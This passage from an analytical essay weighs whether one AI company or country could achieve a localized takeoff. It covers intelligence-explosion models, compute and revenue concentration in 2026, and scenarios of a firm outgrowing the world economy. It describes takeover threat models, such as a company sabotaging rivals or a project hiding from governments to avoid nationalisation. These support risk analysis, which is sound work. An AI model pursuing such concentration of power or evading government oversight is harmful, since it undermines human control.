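Hanson's predictions did well up to 2023, but that record may be a poor guide to the next few years, because for most of the period it covers, companies had little to lose by publishing. Shared architecture doesn't cause leaks, though it still helps a rival use whatever leaks.

### A simpler method that nobody has found yet

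This evidence concerns the kind of AI that companies build now. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that a different kind could still produce a "sharp localized takeoff". He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that large language models lack. In his view, developers make up for its absence with enormous computing power and engineering effort, but no amount of either will turn language models into superintelligence.

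Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. He thinks the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is more or less one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. The instructions for the whole brain have to fit into a fairly small genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and humans. Yet humans invented farming, science and rockets without any further change to this design. If someone discovers how the algorithm works, Byrnes expects AI that can learn almost any job the way a person does. He guesses that training it to human level from scratch would take about one gaming graphics card. He thinks such an AI could foom even without rewriting its own code.

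Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare. He answers the objection that someone would already have found so profitable a method with examples of good ideas that came surprisingly late, such as wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin.

Byrnes also doubts that language models will discover the new method themselves. He expects them to be at most a helpful tool for finding it, like a search engine. If he is wrong about that, the discovery is more likely to come from a company with powerful unreleased models than from a few people in a basement. The takeoff could still be local, because the company would have both the secret and the chips to exploit it.

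Readers of the post raised other objections. One pointed out that several alternatives to the transformer perform about as well but not much better, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Another answered that the alternatives may share a limit because they all take the same general approach. A third said the brain is odd evidence for a simple core, since it is messier than a language model. Readers also doubted that a gaming graphics card has enough memory. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times what such a card holds. This is a serious problem for Byrnes's estimate only if an AI needs about as many stored numbers as the brain has connections.

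One reader thought that without language models there was no good reason to expect a breakthrough within five or ten years. Another thought the falling cost of computation was a reason to expect one. By that reader's estimate, a training run with about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime now costs roughly $200,000 and might cost $30,000 in five years, so many more groups could afford to experiment at that scale.

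Experiments that need little compute would also make a discovery easier to copy. Byrnes himself thinks progress toward such AI depends on researchers who work with small models and publish their results and code. If they publish the crucial idea and it runs on one graphics card, thousands of others can try it within days. The takeoff would be local only if the first group's system doubled its ability many times before others had copies running.

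## How much of the growth process one firm can contain

A firm with a secret algorithm can outgrow the rest of the world only if it can also get everything else its growth requires. An AI laboratory needs chips, electricity and data, and one that moved into robotics would also need steel, motors and land. The firm's share of the world economy rises only while it grows faster than everyone else, so the rise can stop if the firm can neither make nor buy growing amounts of even one input.

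### Nanofactories and the division of labour

On 27 November 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson each published a post on whether a small group could do without the rest of the economy. Yudkowsky had just used arithmetic to explain Engelbart's failure (reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky). If a firm creates only 1% of the progress it uses, making its own work 50% more productive speeds up its total progress by 0.5%, a gain small enough to go unnoticed. He compared this to a nuclear pile in which only 1% of the uranium can take part in the chain reaction.

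Let f be the fraction of progress that a firm makes itself, and m the factor by which it speeds up that part. Total progress then runs at (1 − f) + fm times its earlier pace. This formula assumes that progress inside the firm can substitute for progress outside it. If every advance needs both, as when a new chip design can't be made until a new machine exists to print it, total progress runs at 1/((1 − f) + f/m) times its earlier pace. That multiple can't exceed 1/(1 − f), however large m is.

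| Progress made in-house | Pace if own work is 10 times as fast and can replace outside work | Pace if own work is 10 times as fast but outside work is still needed | Highest possible pace if outside work is still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 9.2 | 100 |

Yudkowsky's example of a technology near the bottom of this table was the molecular factory. For contrast, he imagined sending a modern computer back to 1950, loaded with software but no record of later science. He guessed that even the Soviet Union couldn't have used it to take over the world, because the computing industry relies on chip factories that nobody had yet built. A molecular factory with a library of designs might be enough, because it could make more molecular factories.

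Yudkowsky was willing to believe that nanotechnology would arrive gradually, mainly because somebody has to design and debug whatever the factories make. He pointed out that people already control every bit in a computer, yet it takes millions of programmers to make the bits do something useful. An AI able to do the programmers' work would remove that obstacle. He worried less about nanotechnology than about AI, which he expected to improve itself faster, partly because the world might already have plenty of hardware that nobody knew how to use well.

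Hanson's post mostly excerpted his old essay *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson 1999). In it he argued that futurists expect far too much autarky, or self-sufficiency, perhaps because they still picture their future home as a small tribe that meets its own needs. One of his examples was the nanofactory. He estimated that manufacturing made up about 15% of output, and the physical capital used in it about 5%. Control over individual atoms would directly lower the cost of only that 5%. A factory in a box would also have to handle its own quality control, waste and errors, which would require much better AI than anyone had.

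Hanson also listed the assumptions behind a "local singularity." Progress in some powerful technology must depend only on advances in that technology, and a small group must be able to keep producing those advances at will. The technology alone must also be enough for the group to take over. "The world has not yet seen a technology fitting this description," he wrote.

In the comments, Yudkowsky agreed that automation would increase step by step. But he thought that automating one operation would bring little while people still ran the others, so much of the gain would come only when the last operation was automated. Hanson replied that a highly automated economy could still be specialised, with each group automating one kind of production and shipping parts to the rest. Yudkowsky answered that computers didn't work like that, since the typical computer did its own calculations even though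 sending them to a distant specialised processor cost very little. The AI industry has since moved some way towards Hanson's picture, because laboratories now send most of their calculations to distant data centres full of specialised chips.

Specialisation makes everyone richer, but a firm might accept being poorer for a while if it then grew faster. Suppose that doing without suppliers would cut a firm's output to a third, the loss Forethought uses in its example for countries. The firm would need about 1.6 doublings to recover, which takes 24 years if it doubles every 15 years but seven weeks if it doubles every month. These times assume that isolation doesn't slow growth, but Hanson notes in his essay that isolated regions used to grow more slowly than connected ones.

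### AI that improves AI software

How much a firm must get from outside depends on how much of the work AI has taken over. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguished three types of intelligence explosion. In the smallest, AI improves only AI software. In the next it also improves chip technology, and in the largest it also expands chip production.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as needing less computing power to reach the same capability. A laboratory that finds a more efficient method can get more out of the chips it already has, then use the improved AI to look for the next method. This loop comes closest to Hanson's description of an autonomous technology, because a firm could in principle run it for months inside its existing data centres.

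Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains a common measure of this, the returns parameter:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of inputs to AI research

If research inputs double while efficiency quadruples, r is 2. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research input grows only through better algorithms, which let the same chips do more research. In a simple version of the model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the AI doing the research has become twice as productive. The table shows how many months each successive doubling takes if the first takes six.

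| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 2.1 |

With r at 2, every later doubling would fit into the first 21 months if nothing else got in the way. With r at 0.5, AI has taken over all the research and progress still gets slower in percentage terms. (Davidson's r is a different quantity from the exponent in Ord's equation. In this simple version Ord's exponent equals 2 − 1/r, so both have their threshold at 1.)

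The main objection is that AI research takes experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. A million AI researchers sharing one cluster will spend much of their time waiting for results. Suppose ideas and experiments matter equally, so that doubling both doubles the amount of research, but doubling the researchers alone raises it by only 41%. With a fixed number of experiments, r then has to be above 2 for progress to speed up. Progress now slows down at an r of 1.5, which is well above the threshold for acceleration in the simple model.

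But better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on the same chips every time efficiency doubles, the threshold goes back to 1. This works only if small experiments are informative about large models, and some of the most important inventions have shown their full value only at scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments that compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of neural network. The transformer was about six times as efficient with about 10¹⁵ operations of training, 28 times with 10¹⁷, and, by extrapolation, about 91 times at the scale on which Google introduced it in 2017. A laboratory that could run only the smallest of these experiments would have seen that the transformer was better but underestimated its advantage at scale.

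Dependence on scale also makes r hard to measure. If a company invents a method and then buys far more computing power, the method looks better every year, and a naive calculation would attribute the whole gain to research. During a software explosion, the company would have roughly the same chips throughout. Davidson illustrates the problem with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the new methods seem 3.3 times as efficient. But at the 2025 scale, they might be only 2.5 times as efficient.

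Davidson expects the correction to be small, because he thinks companies probably measure progress every few months, and their training runs don't grow much in that time. It could still decide the outcome if r is close to 1. If research inputs had tripled over the same year, the first figure would give an r of about 1.1 and the second about 0.83. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the measurements that would settle this.

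### What Anthropic's figures imply

In December 2026, the Chinese technology news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) said that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish had attributed many recent gains in capability to better algorithms and not only to more computing power. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish added that progress may speed up further as AI does more of the algorithmic research, even if training runs don't get much bigger. McCandlish also said that Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors.

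McCandlish nevertheless described compute as an important foundation of AI research and development. This is consistent with cheap training runs, because the final run uses only a small part of a laboratory's compute. If an H100 chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that must go on serving customers, but the rest would still pay for many experiments. So although cheap training runs are good evidence that algorithms matter, they only weakly suggest that a laboratory could find those algorithms with few chips.

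The evaluation group METR gathered more direct evidence about the loop by studying Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this, and tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

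The estimate isn't very firm. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that description is accurate, Anthropic has the kind of private knowledge that could sustain a lead.

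A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, offers another explanation. Its pseudonymous author points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement to work through problems at length. AI agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. Anthropic's pace of improvement rose similarly in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the author asks why Anthropic's acceleration shouldn't have come from the same invention, adopted later. If it did, the evidence for a closed loop is much weaker.

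Even if METR is right, a single doubling of the pace doesn't establish that r is above 1. AI could take over half of the research, double the pace and then run into harder problems. A pace that kept rising without a matching rise in chips or staff would count in favour of an explosion.

A laboratory may also have to get data from outside. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public datasets and public training methods from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs. Some of the improvement in data came from filtering and extraction, which AI can do inside a laboratory, and some came from broader collections of what people had written. The tests used relatively easy benchmarks. They also covered only pretraining, the first stage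 of learning from text, so data from a model's own practice might change the balance.

In the software loop, a firm needs access to chips, electricity to run them, and perhaps some new data, but it doesn't need the supply of chips to grow. So one firm can easily contain this loop for a while. But laboratories rent most of their computing power, so a cloud company could end the explosion by taking back its chips, or could demand a large part of the profits for leaving them in place.

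### AI that designs and makes chips

If software progress slows, or if experiments limit it, the firm needs better chips or more of them. AI can help design chips inside the firm, since that work is largely done on computers, and Google already designs its own AI chips. Manufacturing them in-house is much harder. Forethought points out that manufacturing has many essential steps spread across different countries, and that no country could do them all alone without a massive short-term loss of productivity. The most advanced chips need machines from the Dutch company ASML, and a firm that wanted independence would have to rediscover what ASML knows and then make everything ASML buys from suppliers.

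Most firms would therefore keep the design secret and pay another company to manufacture it. This gives them an advantage over rivals on each chip, but the manufacturer controls how many chips are made. If a new design makes each silicon wafer worth ten times as much, the manufacturer can raise its price and use the money to expand production for the firm's rivals too.

Unless it starts with more, a firm that buys its chips can't hold a larger share of the world's computing power than its share of new purchases. Suppose it has 10% of all chips and buys half of each year's output, while the world's stock doubles annually. Its share rises to 30% after one year and 40% after two, then approaches 50%. To hold most of the world's chips in the long run, it must buy most of the chips made each year, against rivals who can see what is happening.

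A company with superior AI might be able to buy the vast majority of AI compute, and Forethought suggests two ways this could happen. Its demonstrations might attract far more investment, or its algorithms might make much better use of each chip. In the second case, it could outbid everyone else and still make money. If a chip earns $10,000 a year for a rival and $50,000 for the leader, the leader can pay up to five times as much.

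The chip loop is also slower. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. By comparison, software with an r of 2 completes its first two doublings in just over ten months in the table above. Better chip designs can add computing power without new factories, but each design has to be manufactured before anyone can use it, and a new factory takes years to build. AI could shorten the delays in chipmaking, but much of that work would take place in the suppliers' factories and on their terms.

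### AI that builds factories and robots

Researchers at Epoch AI argued in 2025 that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work throughout the economy, and much less from automating research. They think research accounts for less of past growth than people tend to assume. They also doubt that AI could take over all of research before it could do many other jobs.

Their case makes a local takeoff by one firm less likely in two ways. First, if AI can do many other jobs by the time it can do all of research, other businesses will be speeding up before the software loop closes. Second, most of the growth will take place in other people's offices, farms and factories. As with the German factory, competition between AI firms would leave much of the gain with their customers. An AI firm with no competitors could charge more and use its profits to buy the factories.

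In the industrial loop, AI directs robots that build more robots, along with the mines, power stations and factories that robots need. A firm with a complete set of these would come close to Yudkowsky's nanofactory, though on the scale of a country. But at first it would need more from outside than a firm in either of the other loops, including land, ores, permits, machine tools and, until the robots were good enough, many human workers. These inputs and the knowledge of how to use them are spread all over the world.

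### One company against $400 trillion

In a Forethought essay on outgrowing the world, Davidson quantifies the race in which a company with a monopoly on frontier AI tries to acquire more physical capital than everyone else combined. The company might protect its monopoly by buying up chips, lobbying for helpful regulation or sabotaging its rivals. It would also fight antitrust cases and try to make the government depend on its services. The monopoly might last months or years.

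If the company spent $1 trillion a year, more than the American government spends on physical capital, it would take two centuries to buy half of the world's $400 trillion of capital. So it has to own capital that reproduces. Davidson supposes that the company already has $1 trillion of such capital and nine months left. If that capital doubles every month, the company ends with $512 trillion, compared with about $400 trillion elsewhere.

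The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time. The table varies the doubling time and keeps the other assumptions the same, including that everyone else's capital stays at $400 trillion.

| Doubling time | Company's capital after nine months | Share of the world's physical capital | Time needed to pass $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 56% | 8.6 months |
| 2 months | $23 trillion | 5% | 17 months |
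| 3 months | $8 trillion | 2% | 26 months |
| 12 months | $1.7 trillion | 0.4% | 8.6 years |

The other assumptions matter less. If everyone else's capital doubled every year instead of standing still, a company whose capital doubled every month would need about two weeks more than the nine months. If it started with $100 billion instead of $1 trillion, it would need a little over three more months. Even $100 billion is more than Anthropic would spend on compute and infrastructure in two years at its autumn 2026 rate.

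Davidson thought the company would probably fail. He would bet against monthly doublings immediately after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do people's cognitive work. He estimated that the doubling time at that point would be about a year (last row of the table). He also thought a government would have very strong reasons to step in, since the company could turn its growing industry into military power. But he expected a company to find it easier than a country to coordinate its actions and to refuse any trade that would help others catch up.

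He later added a note that makes success more plausible. He had been asking what the first AGI could build, but now thinks he should consider the AI that would exist just after a software intelligence explosion. Such an AI might invent machines that reproduce much faster than anything AGI could design at first. The revised argument therefore depends on the software loop. If r is below 1, or if a shortage of experiments has the same effect, the company has to start building with something closer to ordinary AGI, for which Davidson expected a doubling time of about a year.

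Davidson's calculation also treats physical capital as a single quantity, although the company would need many kinds of capital in the right proportions. Suppose it can make every part of its robots except the chips, already buys all the chips that the world's factories can supply, and can't reduce the number of chips in each robot. Its robot production could then double no faster than the chip supply. At the current pace, the chip supply would double once in nine months, whereas the plan requires nine doublings.

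## How concentrated AI was in 2026

At the end of 2026, no company had a monopoly on frontier AI. At least three laboratories were selling models of similar ability, and the one using the most AI chips had only around a tenth of the world's supply. The company in Davidson's scenario already has a monopoly when it begins its race for physical capital.

### The top of the ranking

The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine benchmarks of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one Intelligence Index. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the median for comparable models was 40 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 60 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

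These positions can change within weeks. On 27 October Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Google's best model had 50 points. By 17 November Google had a model with 60, which would have ranked first in October. Anthropic's best public model in late October had 58 points, and the company first passed 62 when it released Fable 5.2 in November. OpenAI reached 62 by 17 November, so it was roughly three weeks behind Anthropic at most.

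Which laboratory leads also depends on the test. GPT-6.2 Astra beats Fable 5.2 by 79 to 75 on Artificial Analysis's trial benchmark for robotics. It also comes first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, although Kan, Megalaa and colleagues call it bad at software engineering (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). If one company were outgrowing its rivals in general ability, it would presumably come first on nearly every test.

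### Models that anyone can download

The best open-weight model roughly shows what the rest of the world can have without the leaders' permission. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes that model's score on a given day and finds when a publicly available closed model first scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

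By this method, the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), when it was 52 days behind Anthropic.

The choice of tests can affect the measured gap more than the choice of date. Willison reported that Kimi scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, three points below the leader. Four days later Artificial Analysis released a new version of the index, on which Kimi scored 46 and the leader 58, so the gap quadrupled although neither model had changed. Private test sets or held-out answers make up 60% of the new index but were a minority of the old one. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests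 but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, even by accident, so the private tests are probably better evidence. If so, the lag is longer than three months.

In cybersecurity, open models lagged closed ones by six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which compares GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models. But CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, was further behind in general abilities than in cybersecurity. It was similar to a closed model from December 2025 in general abilities and to one from February 2026 in cybersecurity. The difference between a three-month lag and a six-month one may therefore come from the tests as much as from the subject.

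### The same results from two laboratories

In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic solved the same famous problem at almost the same time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, grows exponentially with the problem's size. OpenAI released an AI-made refutation on 26 October, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Anthropic posted its own the same month in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which reports that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. That was ten days before OpenAI's announcement, so Anthropic can't have got the idea from it.

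On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). This algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P ≠ NP had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs concern two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. The number of additions and multiplications needed grows only polynomially with the size of the table for the determinant, but must grow faster for the permanent.

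These pairs are useful because they include work by a model that Anthropic had not released, which product rankings can't cover. They make it unlikely that either company was a year ahead of the other in this kind of mathematics. But they are a biased sample. A company with an unpublished proof has good reason to publish it when a rival announces one, so proofs announced on the same day may have been found weeks apart. The pairs also leave out any problem that only one company has solved.

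### Turning months into a ratio

METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. If a follower is L months behind on the same curve,

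leader's time horizon ÷ follower's time horizon = 2^(L/3.6)

| Follower | Lag | Ratio of time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on the Intelligence Index, November 2026 | under 3 weeks | under 1.15 |
| Best open-weight model, December 2026 | 93 days | 1.8 |
| Best American open-weight model, December 2026 | 177 days | 3.1 |
| Best open-weight model in cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | 3.2 to 3.8 |

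The longest time horizon METR found for public models was about 27 hours, measured by how long the tasks take a person. If the leading model can do tasks of that length, the best open-weight model could do tasks that take a person about 15 hours.

This conversion assumes that a lag on one test carries over to another. Raschka's 93 days come from a broad index, the cybersecurity figure from hacking tests, and the doubling time mostly from software tasks. It also assumes that the leader improved at the rate METR measured throughout the lag.

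A ratio of task lengths isn't a ratio of ability, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were nearly equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of task length. Inferring ability from task length should therefore be more reliable for current models, whose horizons run to many hours, than it was for those of 2024. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more fundamentally that no scale of AI capability has equal steps, as degrees Celsius do, so nobody can say how much better one model is than another in general.

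Benchmarks may also exaggerate how fast the leaders are moving. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's benchmark with OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performs in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If benchmarks inflated every model's horizon by the same factor, the ratio between models' horizons wouldn't change, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply. If horizons in real work double only every seven months, a 93-day lag means a 1.35-fold difference in horizon instead of a 1.8-fold one.

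### Who uses the chips and who owns them

Epoch AI estimates how much computing power each of the five largest American laboratories used in December 2025. The table's last column compares Epoch's median estimates with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by then.

| Laboratory | Computing power used, in millions of H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of chips sold |
|---|---|---|---|
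| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | 9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | 8% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | 6% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | 5% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | 3% |

Together the five used about 31% of the chips. If every other user were tiny, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index would be about 210, the same as in a market with 48 equal firms. The true figure must be higher, because there are other large users, such as the leading Chinese laboratories, which Epoch AI has not yet added to its data.

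The shares also depend on an uncertain world total. Leaving out chips still waiting for installation would raise every share, as would a lower estimate of the world's stock. Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate was just over 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. With that total, OpenAI's share would be nearly 12%. The order of the top two is uncertain too, because developers rarely disclose which chips they have. Epoch AI often has to work from their electricity capacity and spending, according to its *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). Google DeepMind could have had anywhere from well under OpenAI's median estimate of computing power to well over it.

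Ownership is much more concentrated than use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google holds around 25% of the computing power sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that comes from its own chips, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Even if the other four had equal shares and each owner outside the group had a tiny share, the concentration index for ownership would be about 1,150, which American agencies would call moderately concentrated.

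Google owns roughly three times as much computing power as its AI laboratory, DeepMind, uses. It rents much of the rest to other firms and uses some for other purposes. Google could raise DeepMind's share from 8% to as much as 25% without buying more chips if it ended those rentals and other uses, but it would lose a lot of revenue, and some of the customers it turned away would be its rivals in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such reserve because they rent most of their chips from cloud companies.

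The estimates for December 2025 also go out of date quickly. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, so some chips in the bottom row of the table should now be counted in the rows of those two competitors.

Computing power doesn't determine who has the best model, at least among companies that all have a lot of it. At the end of 2025 Anthropic had about two thirds as much as OpenAI, and 11 months later it ranked first on the Intelligence Index. Anthropic bought more capacity during those months, so its relative computing power in late 2026 may have been greater than the table shows.

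### A thousandth of world output

OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $100 billion by July 2026, according to Todd (2026) in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) gives $105 billion for August, with over $40 billion at OpenAI and a reported $65 billion at Anthropic. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so the two companies' revenue equals about 0.1% of it.

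Annualised revenue is recent revenue extrapolated to a year, so for a fast-growing company it is higher than the revenue in its accounts. Suppose Anthropic's sales grew by the same percentage each month, from an annual pace of $9 billion at the start of January to $65 billion at the end of July. The company would have taken in only about $17 billion during those seven months.

Revenue also exceeds value added, because it includes what the laboratories pay cloud companies. World output already includes that money as the work of the cloud companies and their suppliers, so counting it again as the laboratories' output would count it twice. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year. Subtracting this from $65 billion leaves $25 billion, before subtracting the company's other purchases. This estimate is rough, because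 sales were probably still rising during the quarter and because national accounts treat research as investment and count it as output. Still, the two companies' share of world output is probably well below 0.1%.

The two companies account for a much larger share of growth in world output than of output itself. Their combined annualised revenue rose by $75 billion between the start of the year and late August. If world output grows by 3% a year, it rose by about $2.1 trillion in that time, so their sales made up between 3% and 4% of the increase, about 35 times their share of output. Revenue overstates the companies' contribution, but correcting for this would reduce both shares by the same proportion.

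### Wider or narrower since 2023

The laboratories' share of the world economy has grown rapidly from a tiny base. You and Bye report that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and rose 3.5-fold in 2026 by August. Their revenue has therefore grown about 42-fold since the end of 2023, while world output has grown by perhaps a tenth.

Anthropic overtook the other company in sales during 2026, going from about 30% of the pair's combined revenue at the start of the year to about 62% by August. In the first quarter its revenue doubled every seven or eight weeks, and at that pace it would have reached half of world output in under two years. Growth then slowed, with revenue doubling about every three and a half months between the end of March and the end of July. At that pace it would take about three years.

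Computing power has also shifted towards the leading laboratories. OpenAI's rose 17-fold in two years, from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales, OpenAI's share rose from about 3% to 9%. If its share kept growing at that rate, it would pass half in about three and a half years. Epoch AI suggests this growth may not continue, because a laboratory can outgrow the chip industry by taking capacity from other uses only while its share is small. Once the leading laboratories have most of the chips, they can grow only about as fast as chipmakers expand production, and the world already spends close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure.

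Closed models' lead over open models has gone up and down without a clear trend. In 2023 the best closed models were far ahead. On SemiAnalysis's combined score, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo had 75.7 points and Llama 2, Meta's open model, had 39.9. By December 2024 DeepSeek's open V3 model was almost level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, with 94.1 points to GPT-4o's 95.5. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its next major model, R1.

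Raschka's figures for the same period differ. He puts R1 130 days behind at its release, compared with 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The two analyses use different tests, and a handful of releases is too few to establish a trend. Epoch AI's average gap widened slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four months in the first part of 2026. The gap narrowed in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open models were 6 to 10 months behind through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months behind in the most recent comparison.

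The gap in capability can also widen while the lag in months stays the same. METR estimates that Anthropic has progressed twice as fast since October 2025 as in roughly the year and a half before, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If the estimate is right, a three-month lag behind Anthropic now represents about as much progress as a six-month lag did in 2024. Epoch AI's general index shows a smaller change, from a three-month lag worth about 7 points in 2025 to a four-month lag worth 8 points in 2026.

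### Unreleased models and an unclosed loop

Almost all these comparisons date models from their release, and as Raschka points out, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If Anthropic had kept Fable 5.1 private for two months, and Moonshot had released Kimi as soon as it was ready, the real lag in December would have been about five months. At METR's doubling time, that would raise the ratio from 1.8 to 2.6. Moonshot may hold models back too, which would shorten the lag again.

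The figures also come from a time when people still did part of the research. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's results puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI does all the work of improving AI, less than a year away. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that full automation now looks closer but thinks an intelligence explosion afterwards is far from inevitable. He takes the doubled pace as evidence against the view that adding AI researchers achieves little without more chips. A shortage of chips for experiments could still slow progress later, as could a dependence on methods that work only at larger scale. He also thinks some of the recent acceleration came from AI progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning.

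Until AI does all the research, a laboratory's growth still depends heavily on money, chips and staff, which several companies can obtain. After that, a small lead could matter far more. If OpenAI stayed three weeks behind Anthropic but time horizons at both companies began doubling every week, Anthropic's would be eight times as long as OpenAI's, instead of about 1.14 times.

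## Whether one country could outgrow the others

OpenAI and Anthropic compete, but both add to American economic output. American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, an important input to a takeoff, but the United States produces only about a quarter of world output.

### Governments and leading projects

Carl Shulman brought governments into the debate in November 2008 with *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (Shulman 2008). He expected a government to nationalise a brain emulation project if the project attracted attention, so he worked out how a private project might avoid being nationalised. It could sell software through an existing company without revealing who had written it, or anonymously approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who controlled large server farms. It could also borrow at extremely high interest, although lenders might have no way to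 collect if the project succeeded.

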